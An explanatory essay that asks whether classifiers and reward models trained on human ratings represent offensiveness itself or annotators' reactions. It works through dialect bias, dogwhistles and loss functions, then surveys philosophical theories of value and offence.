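# Whether features trained on human ratings represent offensiveness or annotators' reactions

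## How human ratings train a model, and what "offensive" can mean

Toxicity classifiers and reward models are machine-learning systems that learn from people's judgments of text. A toxicity classifier scores how offensive, abusive or hateful a comment is, and websites use the scores to decide which comments to hide or send to a moderator. A reward model scores how much people would prefer a chatbot's reply, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. To build either system, developers collect judgments of many thousands of texts, then adjust the system until its scores fit the judgments.

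During training, the system develops internal patterns of activity that vary with how offensive a text is, or perhaps with how readily people call it offensive. For most texts the two go together, so it is hard to tell which one the patterns represent. The answer depends as much on what offensiveness is, and on what makes an internal state represent something, as on how the system works.

### Two cases

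"Wussup", followed by the n-word in the spelling that ends in "a", can be an ordinary greeting between speakers of African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans use. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report that Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, gave this greeting a score of 90%, while "What's up, bro!" scored 7%. A similar gap appeared without a slur. "I saw his ass yesterday", where "his ass" just means "him", scored 95%, and "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%.

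The greeting, called the friendly comment, is the first of two recurring cases. We assume that the two people are friends, both speak the dialect, and neither means any contempt. We have to state these assumptions because the text alone doesn't settle them, even for insiders. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 annotators to judge posts containing slurs that their own communities have reclaimed as terms of solidarity. Agreement was poor. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, it was 0.21 for the slur with the highest agreement of the three and 0.06 for the n-word. The group was small and recruited through networks of AI researchers, so the figures may not generalize. Still, they contradict the simple view that insiders all hear a greeting and only outsiders hear an insult.

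The second case, the coded insult, is the reverse of the first. A dogwhistle is an expression with one meaning for the general public and another, often hateful, for a smaller group who know the code. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "cosmopolitan", which most people take to mean "worldly" and some antisemites use to mean "Jewish". Suppose somebody posts that cosmopolitans have ruined the town. The writer means Jews and expects a few readers to understand, but everyone else sees a complaint about worldly people.

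People do miss dogwhistles. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) gave 62 crowd workers a set of 100 sentences, half of which contained a dogwhistle, and asked whether one was present. The workers were right 66.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They picked the correct coded term from a list of options 49% of the time. These workers knew what to look for, whereas an annotator going through ordinary comments does not. Jennifer Saul, a philosopher who works on dogwhistles, writes on the Oxford University Press blog (2024) about a mural of hook-nosed bankers, a stock antisemitic image. A great many of Saul's friends in the UK failed to recognise it as antisemitic and were sceptical when Saul explained.

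Classifiers also underrate dogwhistles. Mendelsohn and colleagues took 237 hateful sentence templates and filled the gap in each with an ordinary group name, a slur or a dogwhistle. Perspective's average toxicity score was lowest for the dogwhistle versions, though the rest of the sentence was just as hateful.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that the two errors have one cause: the systems judge a message by its vocabulary and surface form instead of by what it does. Newer systems still have this problem. When Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages, 51 of the 55 combinations did worse than an individual native speaker at telling hateful texts from harmless lookalikes. These results don't explain why the systems rely on surface form, but part of the reason is what developers train them to do.

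### From a rating to a score

An annotator, or rater, is a person who labels or compares texts so that developers can train a model on the judgments. A label is the judgment an annotator records. Sap and colleagues studied two collections of tweets. In one, at least three crowd workers sorted each of about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, offensive language or neither. In the other, five workers labelled each of about 100,000 tweets. Developers usually combine the labels for a text into one, often by majority vote, though some keep the percentage of annotators who chose a label.

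The classifier itself is a neural network: a long chain of arithmetic containing adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns the words of a comment into a list of numbers, transforms that list several times, and at the last step combines the final list into a score. Write h for the final list. For a yes-or-no label the last step is typically

score = sigmoid(w · h + b)

In this formula, w · h is the sum of the numbers in h after each is multiplied by its own weight, b is a constant, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Sap and colleagues trained classifiers with this structure, extended to several categories at once.

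A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network, before it computes the score, that varies with some property of the input. It is often a direction. If we treat h as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers, comments with profanity may lie farther along a certain direction than comments without it. That direction is then a feature that varies with profanity. It forms during training, without an engineer designing it, because it helps the network produce the score, or it already exists from earlier training on other text. A feature that varies with profanity doesn't necessarily represent profanity, because it will usually vary with anger too.

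A reward model is a similar network with a different output. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) describes it as taking a prompt and a completion (a candidate reply) and returning a score that stands in for something like safety or helpfulness. The score can be any number, positive or negative. Reward models are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, annotators rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if several people ranked the same outputs, developers combine the rankings. Third, they fit a reward model to the result. Fourth, they train the chatbot so that it tends to produce outputs the reward model scores highly.

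Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that annotators often rate on a graded scale how much better one reply is than another, but that developers commonly keep only the annotator's choice between the two when they train a reward model. The chosen reply may not be good, only less bad than the other. Developers also use AI models as judges, and outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest systems. What follows concerns the human judgments.

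### What the training aims at

The loss is a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels, and training changes the weights to reduce it. The choice of loss determines what a perfect score would be. For the two most common losses, a perfect score is the average label that the annotators would give.

The derivation takes a few lines. Let the label be 1 for "offensive" and 0 for "not offensive". Suppose a fraction p of the annotator pool would call a given comment offensive, and the model gives that comment the score q. The cross-entropy loss, averaged over the pool, is

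loss(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of the cross-entropy loss as q changes is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest at q = p. Squared loss, which averages the squared gap between label and score, is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on the model, so the best q is again p. Miller, Goodman and Smyth, in *On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities*, already treat the squared-loss result as well known. *Causality Detection using Multiple Annotation Decisions* (2022) works through the cross-entropy version for experts who disagree about a label, and finds the minimum at the proportion who agree.

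Now the friendly comment, with made-up numbers. Annotators from group A, who mostly don't know the dialect, call it offensive with probability 0.5. Annotators from group B, who mostly do, call it offensive with probability 0.1. If 80% of the pool comes from group A, the best possible score is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

If 20% comes from group A, it is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18

The comment, the friends and what they meant by it are the same in both cases. But a website that hides everything scoring above 0.3 would hide the greeting based on the first pool's ratings and leave it up based on the second's.

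Suppose a model gives the greeting a score of 0.05, which is right in the ordinary sense because there is nothing wrong with the comment. With the first pool, its average loss is about 1.29 (using natural logarithms), nearly twice the 0.68 of a model that gives 0.42. The loss for a correct score is even larger with the coded insult. If one annotator in ten catches the insult, the best score is 0.1, with a loss of 0.33. A model that gave it 0.9 would have a loss of 2.08, and training would push that score back down.

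Using the majority verdict as the label does not remove the score's dependence on the annotator pool. If we draw five annotators at random from the first pool, the chance that at least three of them call the friendly comment offensive is about 0.35. For the second pool, it is about 0.04. These probabilities become the new best scores, since the label is now the majority's verdict and the loss works as before. The majority rule therefore raises the ratio of the first pool's score to the second's from a little over two to about eight.

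A real collection of tweets contains most comments only once, with a handful of verdicts each, so nobody measures p for a particular greeting. The network has to estimate it from similar comments, and may lump together texts that people would judge very differently. If the input leaves out who wrote the comment and to whom, the best possible score is an average over all the people who might have written those words. The argument also gives no guarantee for texts unlike any in the training data. It does show that a better-trained score lies closer to what the pool would say.

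According to Mendelsohn and colleagues, Perspective's developers openly describe the score as the estimated probability that a reader would perceive the text as having the attribute in question. On that description, a score of 90% for the greeting is a prediction about readers, and its accuracy depends on which readers are considered.

### The same thing with comparisons

Reward models learn from comparisons, so there is no average label to aim at. The standard link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking items from paired contests. If r(X) is the score of reply X and r(Y) the score of reply Y, then

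P(X preferred to Y) = sigmoid(r(X) − r(Y))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. More generally, the difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that annotators prefer one text to the other. If they prefer X to Y 73% of the time, the odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, so the scores differ by about 1. The preferences determine only this difference, so scores of 1 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as scores of 101 and 100. A single reward score therefore has no meaning by itself, and a reward model has no natural zero at which a text stops being acceptable.

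The training loss here is again cross-entropy, applied to the predicted preference, so the makeup of the rater pool affects the scores as before. Suppose two replies have the same content, but X is in mainstream English and Y is in African American English. Group A prefers X 80% of the time and group B prefers it 40% of the time (these figures are also invented). A pool that is 80% group A prefers X 72% of the time, so the loss is lowest when X scores 0.94 higher than Y. A pool that is 20% group A prefers X 48% of the time, so the loss is lowest when Y scores 0.08 higher than X, which reverses the ranking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling comparisons from many people doesn't recover a neutral "human preference". The result is one score that reflects how the developers sampled the people and combined their answers.

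Actual reward models do treat the dialects differently, though the evidence is less clear than in the invented example. Mire and colleagues tested 17 popular models on pairs of replies, one in mainstream English and the other a rule-based machine translation into African American Language (their name for the dialect). All 17 scored the mainstream version higher on average. They also predicted the recorded preferences less accurately when the texts were in African American Language, by 4 percentage points on average. But on pairs of texts that people had written or translated, only six of the 17 favoured the mainstream version. The models may therefore have scored the machine translations lower because they read oddly, rather than because of the dialect.

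### Three senses of "offensive"

The scores therefore estimate whether annotators would label a remark "offensive" or "not offensive", but what they mean by "offensive" can be unclear. In *The Pragmatics of Slurs*, the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger distinguishes three things a person might mean by calling a remark offensive.

One is that some hearer took offence. This is actual offence, and it is a plain psychological fact about the hearer. Another is that it was reasonable for a hearer to take offence, given the evidence the hearer had; this is rational offence. The third is that the remark warranted offence, whether or not anybody took any. Bolinger keeps "warranted" for offence that is morally justified. Philosophers who write about emotions more generally tend to speak of an object's meriting an emotion, and "merited offence" is the handier phrase. (Whether merit and moral justification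 come to the same thing is a question for theories of value.)

Any of the three can occur without the other two. For example, a scholar might be deeply insulted when a reader politely corrects a date in their article. This is only actual offence, since there was no slight and no reason to suspect one.

Offence can be rational without being warranted or actual. In an example from Bolinger, a speaker uses a slur for the person in front of them without knowing that the word is derogatory. Offence would in some sense be unwarranted, because the speaker means no contempt, but it would be perfectly reasonable, because the hearer can't know that. If we also suppose that the hearer is too tired to care, there is no actual offence either.

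An utterance can also merit offence without causing any, because there is no hearer, or because the hearer misunderstands it or shares the offensive attitude. If nobody who reads the coded insult knows the code, nobody takes offence or has evidence that would make offence reasonable, but the writer has still expressed contempt for Jews in public.

Rational offence is the least familiar of the three. Bolinger describes it as proportional to the offence that the hearer has reason to believe is warranted. Suppose an annotator sees the friendly comment without context and, as far as they can tell, there is a 30% chance that a hostile stranger wrote it. If the hostile version would merit offence of 10 on some scale and the friendly version 0, the rational level is 0.3 × 10 = 3. If the annotator then learns that the writer was greeting a friend, the rational level drops to about 0. The merited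 level is 0 in both cases. Something like this may explain why Sap and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect.

Laid side by side, the two cases look like this.

| | Friendly comment | Coded insult |
|---|---|---|
| Actual offence | Some annotators take it, more of them in group A | Few annotators take it |
| Rational offence | None for the friend; some for a stranger who has only the text | Strong for a reader who knows the code; about none for one who doesn't |
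| Merited offence | None | Serious |

The bottom row is the most open to dispute. Bolinger gives three grounds on which a remark may merit offence: the speaker's intention, the breach of a taboo, and the associations of the words. Breaking a taboo supports only mild offence by itself, as when a child tries out a swear word at dinner. Associations can support deep offence even when the speaker means well. The speaker's intention is enough for the coded insult to merit offence. The friendly comment isn't meant to offend, and it breaks hardly any taboo between friends who talk this way. But it contains the n-word, and people who disagree about reclaimed slurs disagree about whether a greeting between two Black friends escapes the word's associations. The case assumes that it does. A reader who disagrees can use "I saw his ass yesterday" instead, which contains no slur and scored even higher.

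An annotator's rating is not quite any of these three. An annotator may call a comment offensive while feeling nothing, because the instructions list a word in it or because other people would mind. Whatever a rating reports, it is something an annotator does on seeing a text, and the training objective contains these ratings but no separate term for merit.

### The score and the feature

The loss rewards a match with human ratings, so the model's output roughly represents those ratings. It is designed to estimate how the pool of annotators would rate a text, not whether the text merits offence. The loss alone does not settle whether the model's internal features also represent ratings.

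Inferring the features from the output is much less reliable, because very different internals can produce the same output. Consider two imaginary networks, both trained on the first pool's ratings and both giving the friendly comment 0.42 and the coded insult 0.1. In the first network, a single direction carries the score, and the last step passes its value on unchanged. The second network has two directions. One varies with whether the writer expresses contempt for somebody, and its value is 0.02 for the friendly comment and 0.9 for the insult. The other varies with how far this pool tends to misjudge that kind of text, which is 0.40 too harsh for the friendly comment and 0.80 too lenient for the insult. The last step combines the two to get 0.42 and 0.1. The networks have exactly the same loss on these comments, so the training objective doesn't favor either, even though only the second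 has a feature that tracks contempt when the annotators misjudge it.

Which of them real systems resemble is an empirical question. A small classifier trained only on 25,000 labelled tweets probably cannot learn what "cosmopolitan" can mean if the annotators missed it. A classifier or reward model built from a large language model may already have that information, because its earlier training covered a vast amount of text, some of which explains dogwhistles outright. On the test where Kruk and colleagues' crowd workers scored 66.8%, GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 85%. This shows that such a model can have information most annotators lack, but not that the information survives training on ratings or that any one feature carries it.

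Examining the network's internal states may not settle whether it represents offensiveness or annotators' reactions, either. Suppose researchers find a single direction that goes up with nearly every comment that people call offensive, and nearly all of those comments do merit offence. The direction then varies both with what people call offensive and with what merits offence. Saying that it represents one of these also implies a standard for when the network gets a comment right or wrong. Which standard applies depends on what gives an internal state its content, and philosophers have rival theories about that.

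Suppose the feature is high for the friendly comment and low for the coded insult. If it represents merited offence, the network is wrong about both comments, much as its annotators were. If it represents how these annotators tend to react, the network is right about both, and the opposite pattern would be an error. If it represents rational offence, whether the network is right about each comment depends on how much the reader knows about the writer and the code. The activity inside the network is the same on every reading, which leaves the question of which one the feature represents.

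## How offensiveness may depend on human responses

If a remark is offensive simply because it tends to offend people, then a feature that represents people's reactions may also represent offensiveness, and the two interpretations differ little. They differ much more if a remark can be offensive regardless of how anyone feels about it. Philosophers have defended both positions and several in between. They have mostly written about other values, such as goodness or funniness, but their theories apply to offensiveness with small changes.

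Such a theory usually includes a biconditional, a statement of the form "x is offensive if and only if ...". Almost everyone can agree that a remark is offensive if and only if it is fitting to take offence at it, but they disagree about which half explains the other. Offence may be fitting because the remark is offensive, or the remark may be offensive because offence is fitting.

### Offensiveness without reactions

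Robust realists think that values exist independently of human responses, as shapes do. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, the philosopher Daniel Jacobson gives the example of a tennis ball. It looks round because it is round, and we can define its shape without mentioning how it looks to anybody. For offensiveness, the biconditional would be:

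x is offensive if and only if x has the property of offensiveness, which does not consist in any response to x, whether actual, possible or fitting.

On this view, someone who correctly takes offence is perceiving offensiveness that was already there. This matches how people ordinarily talk, since they say they took offence because a remark was offensive, not the other way round.

The right-hand side repeats the word that needs explaining. Primitivists accept this because they think the property is basic and has no explanation in other terms, as G. E. Moore thought of goodness in 1903. A realist who wants to say more can identify offensiveness with some other property, as incongruity theorists of humour identify the funny with the incongruous. Saying that x is offensive if and only if x expresses contempt for somebody faces two objections. A historian who writes about a war criminal with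 open contempt need not have written anything offensive, and contempt is itself a human response, so the definition may not free offensiveness from human responses. Critics of the incongruity theory raise the same two objections to it. The matter is still open, since *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?* (Berker 2025) challenges the claim that nobody can say what makes fear, pride or amusement fitting without mentioning those responses.

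The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, which replaced Jacobson's, points out a further problem for primitivism. A primitivist needs a separate basic fact for the admirable, the lovable, the shameful and so on, with nothing to unite them. It is also easier to believe that goodness is independent of human responses than that offensiveness is. Krister Bykvist imagines a world that contains happy egrets but nobody able to value their happiness, and the happiness would plausibly still be good. It is much less plausible that anything could be shameful in a world without shame, or offensive in a world where nobody could take offence.

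### What offends people

Dispositional theorists explain offensiveness by the reactions that people have or would have. The simplest version copies a familiar account of colour, on which a thing is yellow if it looks yellow to normal observers in standard conditions:

x is offensive if and only if x offends normal people in standard conditions.

Jesse Prinz defends a dispositional theory of values, and on one reading Adam Smith did too. One attraction of the theory is that it makes offensiveness an ordinary psychological fact, which a survey could establish. It also explains why beings that never took offence would have no use for the concept of offensiveness.

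However, calling something offensive seems to do more than predict reactions. Jacobson argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that calling a joke funny partly endorses amusement at it, and that a person can admit a joke amuses nearly everyone, themselves included, while denying that it is funny. "Nearly everyone took offence, but there was nothing offensive in it" makes sense in the same way. A dispositional theorist can reply that those people weren't normal or the conditions weren't standard, but that reply depends heavily on what "normal" means. Speakers and non-speakers of African American English may react differently to the friendly comment, though neither group is abnormal.

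A more careful version replaces normal conditions with ideal ones:

x is offensive if and only if people would take offence at x under ideal conditions.

David Lewis proposed a theory of this kind for value in general in 1989. For Lewis, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which mainly means imagining it as fully and vividly as possible. Ideal-observer theorists replace "we" with a single imagined judge who is impartial and knows all the relevant facts. These theories still explain value by reactions, but the reactions are hypothetical, so actual people can be wrong out of ignorance. For example, a reader who suspects that a hostile stranger wrote the friendly comment lacks a fact that the ideal observer has.

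An "ideal" observer is hard to define without evaluative terms. A snob who knows every relevant fact might still take offence when a waiter speaks first, so knowledge isn't enough. If we add that the observer must not be oversensitive, we bring in a standard for when offence is appropriate, and that standard, rather than the observer's reaction, then explains what is offensive. Interpreters of Adam Smith disagree about this. Some take him to be describing the feelings that naturally strike people as proper. Others think his impartial spectator, who sets the standard of propriety, is already a normative idea about how people ought to feel.

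### What merits offence

Fitting-attitude theorists state the standard openly:

x is offensive if and only if it is fitting to take offence at x, or in other words, x merits offence.

Franz Brentano gave the first well-known theory of this kind in 1889, describing the good as "that which can be loved with a love that is correct". A. C. Ewing developed another in the 1930s and 1940s, in which the bad is the fitting object of a negative attitude such as dislike or disapproval. Both theories explain value in general by the fittingness of a response. Applied to offensiveness, they imply that a remark is offensive because offence is a fitting response to it.

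On the fitting-attitude theory, offensiveness is response-dependent, meaning that we can explain it only by reference to a human response. Robust realists reject this. The explanation also uses a normative notion, what it is fitting to feel, which dispositional theorists leave out. David Wiggins described value as what "calls forth or makes appropriate" a certain sentiment. His description leaves open whether the normative notion is needed, because a remark could be offensive merely by causing offence, as dispositional theorists hold, or by making offence appropriate, as fitting-attitude theorists hold.

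A fitting-attitude theory can explain how two people who know exactly how many others a remark upset may still disagree about whether it is offensive. They share an understanding of what it is to take offence but disagree about whether this remark merits it. On a simple dispositional theory, once they agreed on who was normal and what conditions were standard, they could disagree only about how many people the remark upset.

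Fitting-attitude theorists still have to say which facts affect whether a response is fitting. According to the current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the answer varies with the value. A person can be blameworthy without anyone knowing it, but a claim's credibility seems to depend on one's evidence. If every fact counts, the biconditional identifies the offensive with what merits offence. If only the facts within a hearer's reach count, it identifies the offensive with something close to what Bolinger calls rational offence. Fit may also depend on who is responding. Anyone can fittingly be in awe of something awesome, but only the person who did a shameful thing, or someone close to them, can fittingly be ashamed of it. Philosophers disagree about whether offence is more like awe or shame in this respect.

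Many people think fitting-attitude theories get the order of explanation backwards, since it seems natural to explain fit by value. Rowland (2022), in *Value-First Accounts of Reasons and Fit*, examines several ways of doing so. On one account, an attitude is fitting because it is good to have it, but it is fitting to envy the enviable and dread the dreadful, and neither envy nor dread seems good in itself. On another, an attitude is fitting because its object is good or bad, but then everything annoying or fearsome would have to be bad in some way, which isn't obvious. Rowland therefore explores an indirect view, on which an attitude is fitting if it fits according to a standard that it would be better, for its own sake, for people to be guided by. On that view, which comments merit offence depends on which standard for taking offence is best to live by, even if a particular episode of offence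 does no good. Rowland thinks this view avoids the usual objections, but doubts that it explains as much as fitting-attitude theories do.

### Particular emotions, colours and norms

Brentano and Ewing relied on very broad attitudes, whereas neo-sentimentalists explain particular values by particular emotions, such as the shameful by shame and the funny by amusement. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson develop this approach in *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023), but restrict it to what they call natural emotions, which have the same basic motivational structure in every culture. Olson's (2023) review of the book gives their provisional list: amusement, anger, contempt, disgust, envy, fear, guilt, jealousy, joy, pity, regret, shame and sorrow.

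Offence is not on the list. Anger is, though, and D'Arms and Jacobson hold that anger appraises its object as an offence. The nearest biconditional in their theory is therefore:

x is offensive if and only if anger at x is fitting, where the nature of anger determines what it takes to fit.

Yao (2024), in *Priorities*, describes how they arrive at the standard of fit. First they use psychological research to identify an emotion by its usual triggers, how it feels and what it moves people to do. Then they interpret these findings, with help from literature and philosophy, to say what the emotion is about. They conclude that anger is about offences rather than, say, being under someone's power. Ethical argument is then needed to decide which things are offences, so two people who accept the whole theory can still disagree about the friendly comment.

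Critics doubt that facts about human psychology can support conclusions about merit. D'Arms and Jacobson argue that anger is sometimes fitting because it reflects a concern that is deep, meaning people could not give it up without losing a great deal, and wide, meaning it shows up in many other attitudes. Olson replies that hostility to strangers might pass the same test. D'Arms and Jacobson agree that critical reflection can undermine some universal human tendencies, so Olson asks why it couldn't also undermine anger and the desire to retaliate. Olson also finds that their book leaves the nature of fittingness obscure. Yao suspects that the interpretive step already depends on ethical judgments, since someone has to decide which descriptions of anger are sensible. *The alchemists* (2025) raises a related doubt about whether D'Arms and Jacobson can ground values in facts about sentiments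 while also treating those values as fundamental.

Offence might also be a more refined emotion than anger. Jacobson allows in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that resentment may be anger restricted to moral grounds, so that we understand resentment partly by way of wrongness and wrongness partly by way of resentment. That is how sensibility theorists, chiefly John McDowell and David Wiggins, see values in general:

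x is offensive if and only if x merits offence, where we cannot fully understand either offensiveness or offence without the other.

On this view, neither the value nor the response is more basic than the other. The comparison is again with colour. Red things have no simple physical property in common, and there would be no point in grouping them if humans didn't see as they do, yet some things really are red and people know which. Similarly, offensive remarks may have nothing in common that a person could pick out without understanding offence, yet "That was offensive" can still be true. McDowell accepts that the comparison fails in two ways. First, an offensive remark merits offence but may not cause it, whereas a red thing typically causes an experience of red. Second, people argue about values far more than about colours. McDowell thinks these arguments are an advantage, because they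 give people a way to criticise and improve their responses.

Yao describes the underlying idea that a person can grasp an evaluative concept only after taking on at least some of the values and practices that give it a point. If so, an outsider who described anger and its triggers perfectly might still not know what "offensive" means.

Allan Gibbard, an expressivist, accepts the words of the fitting-attitude biconditional but gives a different account of what a speaker does in using them:

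x is offensive if and only if it is warranted to take offence at x, and to call offence warranted is to express acceptance of norms that permit it.

For Gibbard, a norm is a possible rule or prescription, which need not be in force anywhere. He explains the judgment that a comment is offensive by starting from the speaker's state of mind, not from a property that the judgment reports. This accounts for the endorsement that a simple dispositional theory leaves out. It also explains how two people can disagree without either having a fact wrong, since they accept conflicting norms. Sentences like "If the comment is offensive, the moderators will hide it" are a standard difficulty for this view, because a person can say this without accepting any norm about the comment. Gibbard's solution is to treat the content of a judgment as a set of pairs, each combining a complete way the world might be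 with a complete system of norms. The "if" sentence then rules out some of these pairs, as a purely factual sentence does.

### Reasons of the wrong kind

*Toward a Theory of Offense* (Liu, 2021) gives the example of somebody who pays you $100 each time you take offence. You now have a reason to take offence at a polite "good morning", but the greeting is no more offensive than before. This is the wrong kind of reason problem, which threatens any theory on which a thing has a value when people have reason to respond to it in a certain way. In the best-known version, from Roger Crisp, a demon will punish you unless you desire a cup of mud. This gives you a reason to desire the mud without making it desirable.

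One reply is that the money gives you no reason to take offence, only a reason to want to take offence or to try to. In support, some philosophers argue that a consideration is a reason for a response only if you could have the response for that reason, and people can't take offence for money. But the current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that challenges this test. Nate loves surprise parties, but only if they surprise him. There is one for him next door, so it would be good for him to go, and he has a reason to want to. Yet he can't want to go for that reason, because learning of the party would ruin the surprise. The test therefore excludes some reasons that bear on value.

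Other philosophers accept that the bribe is a reason and try to distinguish such reasons from the right kind. An early proposal was that right reasons concern the object of the attitude, and wrong ones concern the state of having it. This correctly classes the $100 as a wrong reason, since it rewards having the attitude. But the proposal fails when a demon threatens to kill you unless you admire him. The threat is a fact about the object of your admiration, the demon, but it doesn't make him admirable.

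A third approach is to take fittingness as basic, as Brentano and Ewing did. A reason is then of the right kind if it helps make the attitude fit its object, which bribes and threats do not. This gives the correct verdicts, but some philosophers object that they have no independent grasp of fittingness, so the account teaches them nothing. D'Arms and Jacobson try to say more by examining individual emotions. Guilt moves people to make amends and shame moves them to hide, which may be why "It wasn't your fault" counts against guilt but not against shame. This approach seems the most useful for offensiveness because it gives an annotator something to check, though it requires an account of what offence is before anyone can say when it is fitting.

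### The moralistic fallacy

A bribe to take offence at a remark, or not to, clearly has no bearing on whether the remark is offensive. Moral reasons are easier to mistake for reasons that do. Suppose a man insults his sister while she is looking after him on the worst night of his life. She may well think it would be wrong to take offence, because he needs her patience, but the insult could still be offensive.

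D'Arms and Jacobson (2000) named this kind of inference the moralistic fallacy. It goes from "it would be wrong to feel this" to "this feeling does not fit its object". Their examples often involve humour. A cruel joke may be funny even if decent people shouldn't laugh at it. The reverse inference also fails. If your friend mishears a harmless remark and is deeply hurt, sharing the offence might be kind, but the remark is still harmless.

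Bolinger defines warranted offence as morally justified offence, which neo-sentimentalists would distinguish from fitting offence. If moral justification depends on everything that bears on whether the sister ought to feel offended, her offence is fitting but not warranted. If it depends only on what her brother did and meant, warranted and fitting offence are nearly the same. Bolinger's grounds for warranted offence (intention, taboo and association) are mostly of this narrower kind.

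Morality remains relevant to what is offensive despite the fallacy. Deonna and Teroni, in *Which Attitudes for the Fitting Attitude Analysis of Value?*, observe that offence may be a moral matter, in which case moral facts about an act help to make anger at it fitting. For example, the fact that a comment degrades people bears directly on whether offence fits, but the fact that a reader would be unkind to take offence does not, because it is a moral fact about the reader's feeling rather than about the comment.

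Reasons that bear on whether an emotion fits are not always easy to tell apart from reasons that don't. Yao discusses an example from *Rational Sentimentalism* in which Ben is ashamed of his parents, who were poor immigrants, and Beth tells him that he can't help who his parents are. D'Arms and Jacobson think that Beth has given him the wrong kind of reason, one that has nothing to do with whether the shame fits. Yao thinks Beth may mean that a person with better values would see the situation accurately and so would not feel ashamed, which would be a claim about fit. Similarly, somebody who says that a decent person wouldn't take offence at the friendly comment may mean that the offence would be unkind, or that a decent person would see there was nothing to take offence at.

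### Whether the explanation is circular

If taking offence at a remark partly involves judging it offensive, then the fitting-attitude biconditional amounts to "x is offensive if and only if it is fitting to judge that x is offensive", which explains nothing. W. D. Ross raised this objection against Ewing in 1939, using the example of admiration. He argued that admiring something involves thinking it good, so we can't explain goodness by fitting admiration. Ewing eventually answered that admiration requires only thoughts about the features that make a thing good, such as a person's courage, and not the thought that it is good.

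Sensibility theorists accept the circle but argue that it is still informative, because it shows how a value and an emotion shape each other. This argument is more convincing for some pairs than for others. We learn something about wrongness from its connection with resentment, a kind of anger, but very little about the funny if it is defined as what merits amusement and amusement is defined as seeing something as funny.

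Deonna and Teroni try to avoid the circle, using anger and offensiveness as their main example. They require that a person be able to understand the emotion without already having the concept of the value, and that the emotion be close enough to the value to explain it. The first requirement rules out the idea that anger is a judgment that something is offensive. They think it also rules out the popular view that anger is a perception of offensiveness, because a person could then describe anger only by mentioning the offensiveness it seems to present. The second requirement rules out the idea that emotions are mere sensations, because a racing heart is not something a remark could merit.

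They propose that an emotion is an attitude that a person takes with the whole body towards something in the world. To be angry is to feel oneself ready for hostility. This description doesn't use the concept of the offensive, and they must also explain when anger fits without using it. If you are reading on a park bench and a man sits down very close and starts a loud phone call, your anger fits because of the noise, the closeness, the interruption and his apparent obliviousness to you. These are ordinary facts, and in this situation they make up the offence. We first learn the concept from plain cases like this, then extend it to harder ones, such as a long wait for an appointment or a political scandal abroad. The cases are alike in that they all merit a hostile kind of response.

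This largely answers the objection, but it relies on the word "merit", which Deonna and Teroni do not explain in other terms. The right-hand side of their biconditional no longer contains the concept of offensiveness, but it still contains a normative concept. Fitting-attitude theorists can accept that, since they never claimed to explain value without one. The account also assumes that the relevant emotion is anger, and some philosophers think that taking offence is different from anger.

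### What taking offence is

In *Offense to Others* (1985), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that preventing serious offence is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition, even when the conduct harms nobody. For this purpose, he counted as offence almost every mental state that people dislike, including disgust, embarrassment, anxiety and passing annoyance, provided that somebody's wrongful conduct caused it. Liu objects that this definition is too broad for moral psychology, because it includes the reaction to a foul smell, and nobody reacts to a smell inappropriately. Liu also finds it too narrow, because people take offence at bad taste and poor manners that violate nobody's rights. Liu adds that Chinese and German have words for taking offence that don't apply to smells, which suggests that the English word is ambiguous.

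Sneddon, in *Offense and Offensiveness*, describes offence as a moralized bad feeling. Sneddon explains offensiveness separately, by symbolic value, so an act or object is offensive because of what it stands for. Sneddon also thinks that people give claims of offence and offensiveness more credence than they deserve, and that genuine moral problems of either kind are rare.

On Liu's own theory, the moral element is a norm. A person takes offence at an act only if they endorse some norm and judge that the act violates it. In one example from Liu's own life, a drunken student on Saint Patrick's Day heard Liu's Chinese name, then bowed and greeted Liu in Japanese, as if the difference didn't matter. A white friend who heard the story later could also take offence, although nobody had insulted the friend, because Liu and the friend both endorse a norm of racial equality. The theory also explains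 why people hesitate to say that an animal has taken offence. A goose defending its nest is obviously angry, but it probably doesn't endorse any norms. The theory seems to escape the circularity objection too, since judging that someone has violated a norm isn't the same as judging that they have been offensive.

Liu argues that such offence is apt only if the norm is universalizable, which means that both the person who takes offence and the person who gives it can have reason to accept the norm. If a coffee purist takes offence when a friend adds sugar, the offence is inapt because the friend has no reason to accept a rule against sugar. A guest can aptly take offence when a host serves food that the guest's religion forbids, even though the host may have no reason to accept the prohibition. Liu responds to this apparent counterexample by arguing that the host does have reason to accept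 another norm, that nobody should serve guests what their religion forbids.

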